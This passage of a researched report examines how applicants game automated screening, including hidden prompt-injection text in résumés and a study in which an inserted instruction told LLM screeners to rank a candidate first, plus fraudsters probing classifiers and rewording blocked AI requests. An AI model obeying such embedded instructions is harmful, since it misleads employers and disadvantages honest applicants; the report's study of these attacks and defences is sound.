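| Survey by Greenhouse | US hiring managers who have caught hidden prompts | 22% |
| Survey by Greenhouse | US job seekers who say they have used them | 41% |

Unlike the companies, which count résumés, the surveys count people. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who examines 25 closely has a 22% chance of finding at least one, so the managers' answers are consistent with the low estimates.

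The job seekers' answers are harder to explain. If 41% of them hid text in one application out of 40, about 1% of résumés would contain it. But someone who has added hidden text to a résumé probably sends the same file to many employers. Some of the 1,200 respondents may have understood the question more broadly and counted visible keywords chosen with the software in mind.

The 10% figure from ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, may include résumés with text that nobody hid on purpose, since templates and file conversions can leave invisible text behind. Zhang and colleagues' rules flagged about 2% of résumés for a language model to check, and it classified roughly half of those as harmless. Accidental text could explain part of the gap between 1% and 10%, but probably not all of it. The company may also attract different applicants or use a more sensitive detector.

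Hidden text is cheap to detect. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of checking all their résumés at about $20. In one test, two general-purpose prompt-injection detectors caught at most 7% of cases, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other. The hireEZ detector does better because it looks for text that software can read but a person can't see, so it doesn't catch false claims in visible text.

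Applicants can lose a job opportunity if recruiters find hidden text in their résumés. One recruiter told The New York Times that she finds it almost every week and rejects the candidates responsible. A consultant who added instructions to his résumé was invited to five interviews within days, but at least one recruiter rejected him after discovering the instructions. Automatic rejection can also exclude people who did nothing wrong on purpose. Tianlong Chen, who worked on the hireEZ study, told Duke that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text.

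### A trick that works while few people use it

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether hidden text changes hiring decisions, partly to avoid harming real applicants. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on invented applicants in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They had two language models rank ten résumés for an IT support job, and added one sentence to some of the résumés that either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate first.

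In the simplest test, all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one résumé contained the sentence.

| Model | Added sentence | Average places gained | Rankings in which the candidate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.4 | 60% |

The average place among ten equal candidates is 5.5, so a gain of 4.2 places puts a candidate at or near the top. But the gains shrank as more résumés contained the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, they almost disappeared when eight out of ten résumés contained it.

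This is partly because a candidate can only move up a ranking if another moves down. If all ten candidates use the same trick, their average gain in rank must be zero. Some employers instead score each résumé separately and pass everyone above a fixed threshold. A trick that raises scores could then help every applicant who uses it.

In another test, five candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. Baxi and colleagues conclude that adding a one-sentence instruction can occasionally lift a weaker candidate above a stronger one, but their figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest that it usually did. The instruction raised the less experienced candidates by an average of 6.5 places. Even if they had always started in the bottom five places, their average starting place would have been eighth, so they must have finished between first and second on average. With GPT-4o-mini,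 the average gain was 2.6 places.

Baxi and colleagues' experiment suggests that hidden text works best when few competing applicants use it, which would usually be the case if only about 1% of real résumés contain it. But most applicants who hide text hide keywords, which the experiment didn't test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many screens first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, which may keep a bare instruction from reaching the model that ranks applicants. Employers who try to make the model more resistant may reject more honest applicants. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested two such defences, which reduced successful attacks by 10.1% and 15.4% but increased false rejections by 12.5% and 10.4%.

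### The same qualifications in different words

An applicant may not need a trick if wording and layout strongly affect the screening result. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways: the original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one in the polished style of AI writing, and one with errors like those from file conversion. An automatic check removed versions that had changed the candidate's qualifications.

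Six small language models that anyone can download then scored each résumé separately. Chen and Xiao compared the scores of pairs of candidates and found that switching both résumés from the original to another version changed the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases, depending on the model. These changes include ties that became preferences as well as reversals. Some pairs were equally qualified, so either order was acceptable.

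For comparison, the researchers tested two simple keyword-matching programs. Rewriting the résumés changed the programs' decisions in only 4% to 5% of cases, because the new versions kept most of the keywords. But the programs scored the stronger candidate higher less than half the time, while the best language model did so 78% of the time.

If a screen reacts like this to wording, different versions of one résumé will often get different results, so it is worth trying several. When an employer accepts only one application per person, the applicant has to test the versions on a stand-in for the employer's screen and submit the best one. Even a stand-in that uses the employer's own language model can mislead, because the applicant doesn't know what instructions the employer gives the model. When Chen and Xiao changed only the format of the prompt, the share of pairs in which one model scored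 the stronger candidate higher rose from 32% to 55%.

An applicant who correctly guesses which language model an employer uses to screen résumés may benefit from writing a résumé with the same model, even without asking it for a score. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found in 2025 that language models tend to prefer résumés they wrote themselves to ones written by people, even when the content is equally good. In their simulations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

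Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested how well nine language models recognise the better of two candidates. They used real job advertisements to generate pairs of résumés in which one candidate had one to three more relevant qualifications than the other. The best models chose correctly in 98% to 99% of cases when the difference was three qualifications. Accuracy ranged from 44% for Llama 3.3 70B to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4 when the difference was one. Most errors were refusals to choose, which don't help an employer who needs a complete ranking.

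The models were on average 9 percentage points less accurate on real résumés from an online forum. Newer and larger models generally did better, so current ones may make fewer mistakes than those tested. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many applicants for competitive jobs differ by only one qualification. When applicants are that close, wording and layout can easily decide their order, and gaming is most likely to change the result.

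Castleman and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude were not consistently better at judging résumés they had generated themselves. The study grouped each pair under a single generating model, so it couldn't detect a preference for one model's writing over another's. Its result is therefore compatible with the finding that models prefer their own writing.

Lee Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy for unequal access to writing tools in *Two Tickets are Better than One* (2025). The employer has its own language model rewrite every résumé it receives, and considers both the original and the rewritten version. Suppose a qualified applicant's own wording passes the screen 20% of the time and a version rewritten by AI passes 60% of the time. Without the remedy, an applicant who uses AI is 40 percentage points more likely to pass. With it, an applicant fails only if both versions fail. If the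 versions pass or fail independently, the chances are

- without AI: 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 68%
- with AI: 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

The gap shrinks to 16 points, and further rewrites would shrink it more. Cohen and colleagues prove that with enough rewrites, the outcome no longer depends on which tool the applicant had. Their guarantees assume that the employer sets the threshold high enough to keep out every unqualified applicant. A real employer would make some mistakes, and the rewrites would also give unqualified applicants more chances to pass. The scheme also would not help against invented experience, because the employer's model would polish it too.

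### What a cover letter used to show

Employers who read the applications themselves also have a problem with cheap writing. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly action can reveal a person's ability. It has to cost able people less than others, so that only they find it worthwhile:

cost to a strong applicant < benefit < cost to a weak applicant

Suppose a letter tailored to a particular job is worth $20 to an applicant because it improves her prospects. A strong applicant understands the job and writes the letter in half an hour, which costs her $10 worth of time. A weak applicant needs two hours to work out what to say, which costs $40. Only the strong applicant writes one, so the employer can infer that an applicant who sends a tailored letter is strong. If a writing tool reduces the cost to $1 for both, they both send letters, and the employer can no longer tell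 them apart this way.

Cover letters used to be useful because the effort of writing one depended partly on the applicant's ability, whereas the price of coaching in the earlier school example did not.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect in programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal addressed the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent writing it.

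Before language models became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. Later, employers' preference for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the hiring website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

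To estimate who lost work because of these changes, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers had little else to judge ability by, since reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of its variation, so they gave more weight to price. This put able workers at a disadvantage because they tend to charge slightly more.

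Average wages fell by 5% in the simulation, and workers as a group were 4% worse off. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than offset hiring less able workers. The total value of the market fell by only 1%, so the main effect was on who got the work. These estimates are for an extreme case in which proposals lose all their value and employers don't find a substitute. They don't measure how hiring on Freelancer.com has changed.

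### When a letter takes one click

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same website from around April 2023, when it introduced a tool that writes a cover letter from the job description. The data include 5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Workers wrote 17% of the letters with the tool, and usually submitted its draft with little or no editing.

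After the launch, the correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79%. The tool may not have caused the whole decline, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier and some workers probably used that. Employers couldn't tell which letters a machine had written, so they had reason to discount all well-tailored letters, including those people had written themselves.

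Cui and colleagues estimate that the tool initially raised workers' chance of being contacted by 3.56 percentage points, from an average of about 7%. The estimate is imprecise, and the benefit faded after two months. The inserted sentences in Baxi and colleagues' experiment also lost their value as they spread, although that experiment involved competition for places in a ranking.

*Labor market signals* (2026), a paper listed by Tilburg University, reports two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't get applicants more interviews. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people. This gives applicants a reason to hide their use of AI, and recruiters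 a reason to want a reliable detector.

Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia Business School, argues that cheap writing can sometimes make ability easier to see. In an interview with the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, he says that the result depends on whether the tool improves the applications of strong or weak candidates more:

new gap = old gap + strong candidate's improvement − weak candidate's improvement

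Suppose recruiters rate cover letters out of 10, and a strong candidate gets 8 and a weak one 4. A writing tool adds 1 point to the strong candidate's letter and 4 points to the weak one's. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 1, so a recruiter can easily confuse the two candidates. But if the task is to analyse data and the score has no upper limit, a skilled analyst might gain 6 points from the tool and a beginner only 2. The gap then grows from 4 points to 8, so the employer should encourage everyone to use the tool.

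In 2023, Cowgill and two colleagues asked people with some experience in data science or consulting to write pitches for a job they were qualified for and one they weren't, then improve them with ChatGPT. People with hiring experience guessed which writers were experts. Their guesses were 4% to 9% less accurate for the improved pitches, because ChatGPT had helped the weak ones much more than the good ones. Fradkin objected that few real experts would take part in an online study for about $12 an hour. Cowgill agreed that the study was only a proof of concept and didn't claim that the same would happen everywhere.

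The results from Freelancer.com also suggest that writing tools help weaker applicants most. Workers who had written the best letters before the launch gained 27% less from the tool than those who had written the worst.

### What employers use instead

Employers have turned to evidence that is harder to produce with a writing tool. On Freelancer.com, the correlation between workers' review scores and whether employers contacted them rose by 5% after the site launched its writing tool. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 39% of US hiring managers said they were conducting more in-person interviews to check that applicants were genuine.

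Other employers have automated the interview too. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026) reports a survey of 2,950 active job seekers. The share who had faced an AI interview was 13 percentage points higher than six months earlier, and 38% of respondents had abandoned an application because it involved one. An interview takes far longer than sending a résumé, so making many attempts is time-consuming, but honest applicants have to spend the same time on each interview. Applicants can also use AI in interviews. In the 2025 survey, 32% of US hiring managers said they had caught candidates reading AI-written answers, and 18% said they had encountered deepfakes.

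In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests and short trial contracts. An employer could, for example, pay someone to do the first 10% of a job before deciding whether to offer the rest. Such a trial is much harder to game, because the most reliable way to pass is to do the work well. But employers on Freelancer.com often get 60 bids within a few minutes. They can offer a trial to only a few of the bidders, and still have to choose which ones.

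A platform could also charge for applications to make people more selective. Freelancer.com limits free members to six bids a month and gives those who pay $8.95 100 bids, at about 9 cents each. That is too little to deter many people. A higher fee wouldn't restore what the cover letter used to show, because strong and weak applicants would pay the same amount, and the fee would mainly screen out people who couldn't afford it.

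Relying on past work has a similar drawback, because new freelancers have no reviews. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift towards reviews may favour established workers over newcomers. A good letter used to be one of the few ways for a newcomer to stand out.

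## What stated accuracy is worth in high-stakes decisions, 2019 to 2026

When a classifier screens insurance claims, loans or benefits, a flag can delay a payment or start an investigation. As with flagged students, the share of flags that are correct depends partly on how common the offence is. Probing makes the classifier's stated accuracy even less informative.

### Ten thousand claims

Suppose an insurer's classifier screens 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. In tests, it caught 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. At those rates, it catches 450 fraudulent claims, misses 50, and flags 190 honest ones. About 70% of its flags are right (450 out of 640).

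Now suppose half the fraudsters probe the classifier before they submit a claim, and it catches only 20% of their claims. It catches 50 of their 250 claims and 225 of the other 250, or 275 in total. It misses 225 fraudulent claims instead of 50, and only 59% of its flags are right. If s is the share of fraudsters who probe, then

share of fraud caught = 0.9 − 0.7s

The stated 90% is the best case, when nobody probes the classifier. The overall share of correct decisions hardly reflects the effect of probing, because it falls only from 97.6% to 95.9%. A program that never flagged anything would be correct 95% of the time.

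The insurer can catch more fraud by lowering the threshold for a flag, but it will then flag more honest people. How many more depends on how much the scores of honest and fraudulent claims overlap. The table was calculated on the assumption that the scores of honest claims, ordinary fraudulent claims and probed claims each follow a bell curve of the same width.

| Share of honest claimants flagged | Honest claimants flagged | Fraud caught | Fraud missed | Flags that are right |
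|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 275 | 225 | 59% |
| 5% | 475 | 322 | 178 | 40% |
| 10% | 950 | 363 | 137 | 28% |
| 36% | 3,400 | 450 | 50 | 12% |

To get back to catching 450 fraudulent claims, the insurer has to flag about 3,400 honest claimants, 18 times as many as before. The table's figures depend on how the scores are spread, and they hold only if the fraudsters don't probe the new threshold. Probing it would let them lower their scores again, while the honest claimants stayed flagged.

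### Fraud that the records count as honest

Developers usually test a classifier on past cases kept out of its training data. If those cases date from before anyone probed the classifier, the test can't measure how well it withstands probing. A fraud classifier's 90% accuracy on such a test is still correct for fraudsters who don't probe, but the test doesn't measure how many do.

New records don't reveal the problem either if the insurer investigates only flagged claims. It now finds 275 frauds instead of 450, which a manager could easily mistake for a 39% fall in fraud. The insurer pays the 225 fraudulent claims it missed and records them as honest, so a test of the classifier on these records would show no misses.

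Retraining on the same records can make matters worse. The records list 50 of the 250 probed claims as fraudulent and the other 200 as honest. Even if these claims shared a feature that no honest claim has, a new classifier would give claims with that feature a fraud probability of about 20%, when the correct figure is 100%.

Correct labels can also arrive late. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) analyses credit data in which a borrower has defaulted if a payment is at least 90 days late during the following 18 to 24 months. A lender that waits for these outcomes before retraining will be using data on behaviour from up to two years ago.

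### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Gaming is a special case in which people change the features they present in response to the institution's rule.

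Ordinary training looks for the rule with the smallest average error on a fixed set of cases. In performative prediction, the cases depend on the rule. If D(θ) stands for the cases that appear when the institution uses rule θ, the quantity to minimise is

performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on D(θ)

where the loss measures how bad each error is. A rule with the lowest possible performative risk is performatively optimal. A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the cases it produces gives the same rule again.

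A stable rule can still make many mistakes. The school in the earlier example wants pupils with an ability of at least 60, and each pupil can buy up to 20 points of coaching. If the school publishes a threshold of 60, pupils with abilities from 40 to 60 all score exactly 60. The school later sees from their classwork that most of them are unqualified, and raises the threshold to 61. This repeats every year until the threshold reaches 70. Pupils with abilities from 50 to 70 now score exactly 70, and just over half of them are qualified, so the school has no reason in its data to go higher. With ten pupils at each level of ability, it admits 100 unqualified pupils a year. It would admit none with a threshold of 80, but retraining never raises the threshold that far.

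Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the cases shift when the rule changes by one unit. γ is the least that the loss function curves around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the function's slope can change when the rule or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original size. A lender that waits two years for outcomes before each round would need 20 years to do this.

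If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that scored 18,357 people from a real credit dataset. The simulated applicants could change three of their ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but swung back and forth when they were easy to change, as in the simulation by Björkegren's group. The bank always knew who would default, even among the people it rejected. An insurer that records missed fraud as honest doesn't have such data, so the theorem's guarantee only partly applies to it.

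The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that, unlike strategic classification, this approach assumes that people's responses change smoothly with the rule and doesn't model what each person gains and gives up by responding. The institution therefore doesn't need to know what anyone gives up, but it still has to find out whether ε is small enough.

Later work relaxes the conditions. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), retraining can also settle when several institutions retrain at once, if the loss meets suitable conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) links stability to low regret, meaning that a learning method does almost as well over time as the best fixed rule would have.

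Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when predictions have a strong influence. In his example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video, and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video's quality alone accounts for 10 minutes of watching, and each predicted minute adds two more. Starting from a prediction of zero, retraining gives 10, 30 and then 70 minutes, and the numbers keep growing. Hardt adds a penalty δ for large predictions, which changes the update to

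next prediction = (10 + 2 × last prediction)/(1 + δ)

With δ = 4, the predictions are 2, 2.8 and 3.12, and they settle at 3.33. This final prediction is far below the actual watch time of 16.7 minutes, but it is proportional to the video's quality, so the platform still ranks videos correctly.

The result requires some part of the outcome to be independent of the prediction, as quality is here. It also assumes that videos with the same features and the same prediction keep getting the same average watch time. Fraudsters who copy the features of honest claims change what those features mean, so the result probably doesn't apply to an insurer's fraud screen.

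### Claims, identity checks and fraud screens

Perdomo and colleagues say it is well known that fraudsters adapt to the systems meant to detect them. How easily they can probe those systems depends on the service. An insurer may take weeks to decide a claim, and each claim needs a policy and a plausible loss. An online identity check often returns a result within minutes and allows another try, because honest users sometimes submit blurred photographs.

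In July 2025, people in Britain got past a check on the chat service Discord that estimates a user's age from a live picture of their face. They pointed the camera at a character from the video game *Death Stranding*, whose expression the player can control. The fraudster in Kenya with 30 SIM cards, by contrast, needed months.

Such cases show that probing or guesswork can succeed, but not how often, because records of the failed attempts stay in the company's files. An insurer could check its own data for a cluster of claims scoring just below the threshold for a flag, like the cluster that exposed manipulation in Colombia. Outsiders would need the scores to do the same.

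Classifiers that screen requests to AI models have the same weakness, because a user can reword a blocked request and try again.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

Honest people pay part of the cost of protecting a classifier against gaming. Milli and colleagues measure this cost as the social burden:

social burden = average lowest cost of getting accepted, among people who deserve it

The social burden here is the average amount honest claimants spend to have their claims accepted, counting those who are accepted without spending anything as zero. Suppose an honest claimant whom the insurer flags can clear herself with a $50 report from a mechanic. If the insurer flags 2% of honest claimants, the burden is $1 per honest claimant. If it flags 36%, the burden is $18. If the report costs $100 in rural areas, the burden there is $2 at the lower flag rate and $36 at the higher one, so the gap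 between town and country grows from $1 to $18 as the flag rate rises.

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally in their model. They assume that looking more deserving always takes effort or money, while looking less deserving takes neither. Any rule then works like a threshold on the probability that a person deserves acceptance. An institution that ignores gaming accepts everyone who appears more likely than not to deserve it. If it raises the threshold to improve accuracy after people adapt, the social burden must rise too.

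The most accurate threshold is not always the best choice. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster. People who need help may find a strict rule very hard to meet, but false claims use up scarce resources, so the researchers recommend an intermediate threshold.

They also examined 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. As the threshold rises, the social burden grows faster for black borrowers, however hard it is to raise a score by a point, provided it is equally hard for everyone. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to raise them and didn't observe anyone trying.

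In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) consider two groups that must meet the same published rule, though one can adapt to it more easily. They find that the errors in the school example are general. Even an institution that knows exactly how hard it is for each group to adapt will wrongly admit some members of the group that adapts more easily and wrongly exclude some members of the other.

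Hu and colleagues show that paying part of the second group's costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the school's first group pays $100 a point for coaching and the second pays $200, and the school considers rejecting a qualified pupil slightly worse than admitting an unqualified one. Its best threshold is 70, which admits exactly the qualified pupils from the second group but also 100 unqualified pupils from the first.

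If the school pays half of the second group's coaching bills, both groups pay $100 a point, and the school can avoid all mistakes by raising the threshold to 80. But a pupil in the second group with an ability of 65, who used to buy five points for $1,000, now needs 15 points, which cost $1,500 even with the subsidy. No pupil in either group is better off. The school gains only if avoiding 100 mistakes is worth more to it than the $210,000 it spends on the subsidy. The pupils and the school would all prefer that coaching didn't exist, and Hu and colleagues find that this is often true in such cases.

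### Legal duties on accuracy

The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, decide who gets essential public benefits, or set prices for life and health insurance.

Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. It must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and include measures against deceptive inputs where appropriate. If the system continues to learn after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. Retraining on records that list missed fraud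 as honest could arguably create such a feedback loop.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act doesn't define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle". They read its robustness rule as covering unintentional causes of error, and its cybersecurity rule as covering deliberate attacks. Gaming fits neither category well. An applicant who rewords a form acts deliberately, but is an ordinary user of the system, so may not count as an unauthorised third party. Nothing in Article 15 expressly says that the stated accuracy must come from a test in which people adapt to the system. Technical standards could require this, but Nolte and colleagues expected them to take several more years.

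These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit, employment, education and other listed uses. For high-risk systems in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

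Many fraud screens will remain exempt after that. The Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. In *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, published on Mondaq, the law firm William Fry writes that the Commission's draft guidelines apply this exclusion to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. The firm adds that systems used only to manage insurance claims also fall outside the high-risk category. The insurer in the example could therefore probably use its classifier without meeting Article 15, even though fraudsters have a strong incentive to probe it. The entry on public benefits has no exception for fraud detection.

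### Rights to an explanation

European data protection law already gives people some rights over automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to an explanation that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

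The company has to describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that the customer can tell which of her personal data it used. It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm itself (*The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, on the Swiss legal site CDBF). If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests of both sides (*Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, MLex, 2025).

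In the United States, lenders must send an adverse-action notice when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, the notice must give the main specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the right to dispute errors.

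Both systems let a lender give reasons without publishing the weights in its formula. These rights help people whom a classifier wrongly rejects, but they don't reveal the cases it wrongly accepts, because nobody complains about those.

### What audits, appeals and tests cost

An insurer can look for missed fraud by investigating a random sample of the claims its classifier passes. In the example with probing, the classifier passes 9,535 claims, of which 225 are fraudulent. An audit of 400 would find about nine of these, compared with two if nobody probed. Fraudsters can't reduce their chance of selection by rewording a claim. The audit also gives the insurer correct labels for some of the fraud its classifier misses.

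At $100 per investigation, the audit costs $40,000, or more than $4,000 for each fraud it finds. It also subjects about 391 honest people to an investigation, twice as many as the classifier flags. Finding nine frauds in a sample of 400 is consistent with anywhere from about 100 to 400 missed frauds in total. Nine examples are also very few for retraining the classifier.

In-person checks make it harder to submit many versions of a claim. A fraudster can reword a description of a damaged car in seconds, but has to show an inspector a real car. If each inspection takes half an hour, checking all 10,000 claims takes 5,000 hours of staff time, or about three people working full-time for a year. In-person checks are also harder on claimants who live far away or can't take time off work. And they depend on honest record-keeping, which Colombia's home interviews seem to have lacked.

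Appeals to human reviewers correct some wrongful flags. Suppose half of the 190 honest claimants appeal, and reviewers clear 90% of them. About 85 people get their money, and about 105 don't. People with more time, confidence or professional help are more likely to appeal, so the remaining errors may fall mainly on those with the fewest resources. Fraudsters can appeal too. If all 275 who were caught appealed and reviewers wrongly cleared 10%, the insurer would pay about 27 fraudulent claims that the classifier had flagged. Appeals don't find any of the 225 frauds that the classifier missed.

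The insurer can also pay testers to probe the classifier before using it. They might take 100 fraudulent claims, reword them in response to the classifier's answers, and find that it still catches only 20. This takes skilled labour, and the insurer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the classifier. The researchers who got past Cylance's antivirus program needed about a week. More skilled or patient fraudsters might do better than the testers, so the result is meaningful only alongside the number of queries and hours the testers used.

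The insurer needs an audit as well as the testers' result to estimate what share of real fraudsters probe. The classifier misses 10% of fraud if nobody probes and 80% if everyone does. If the insurer estimates from the audit that the classifier misses 225 of 500 frauds, or 45%, then about half of the fraudsters are probing. If the audit covers only 400 claims, the true share could be from about 25% to 70%.
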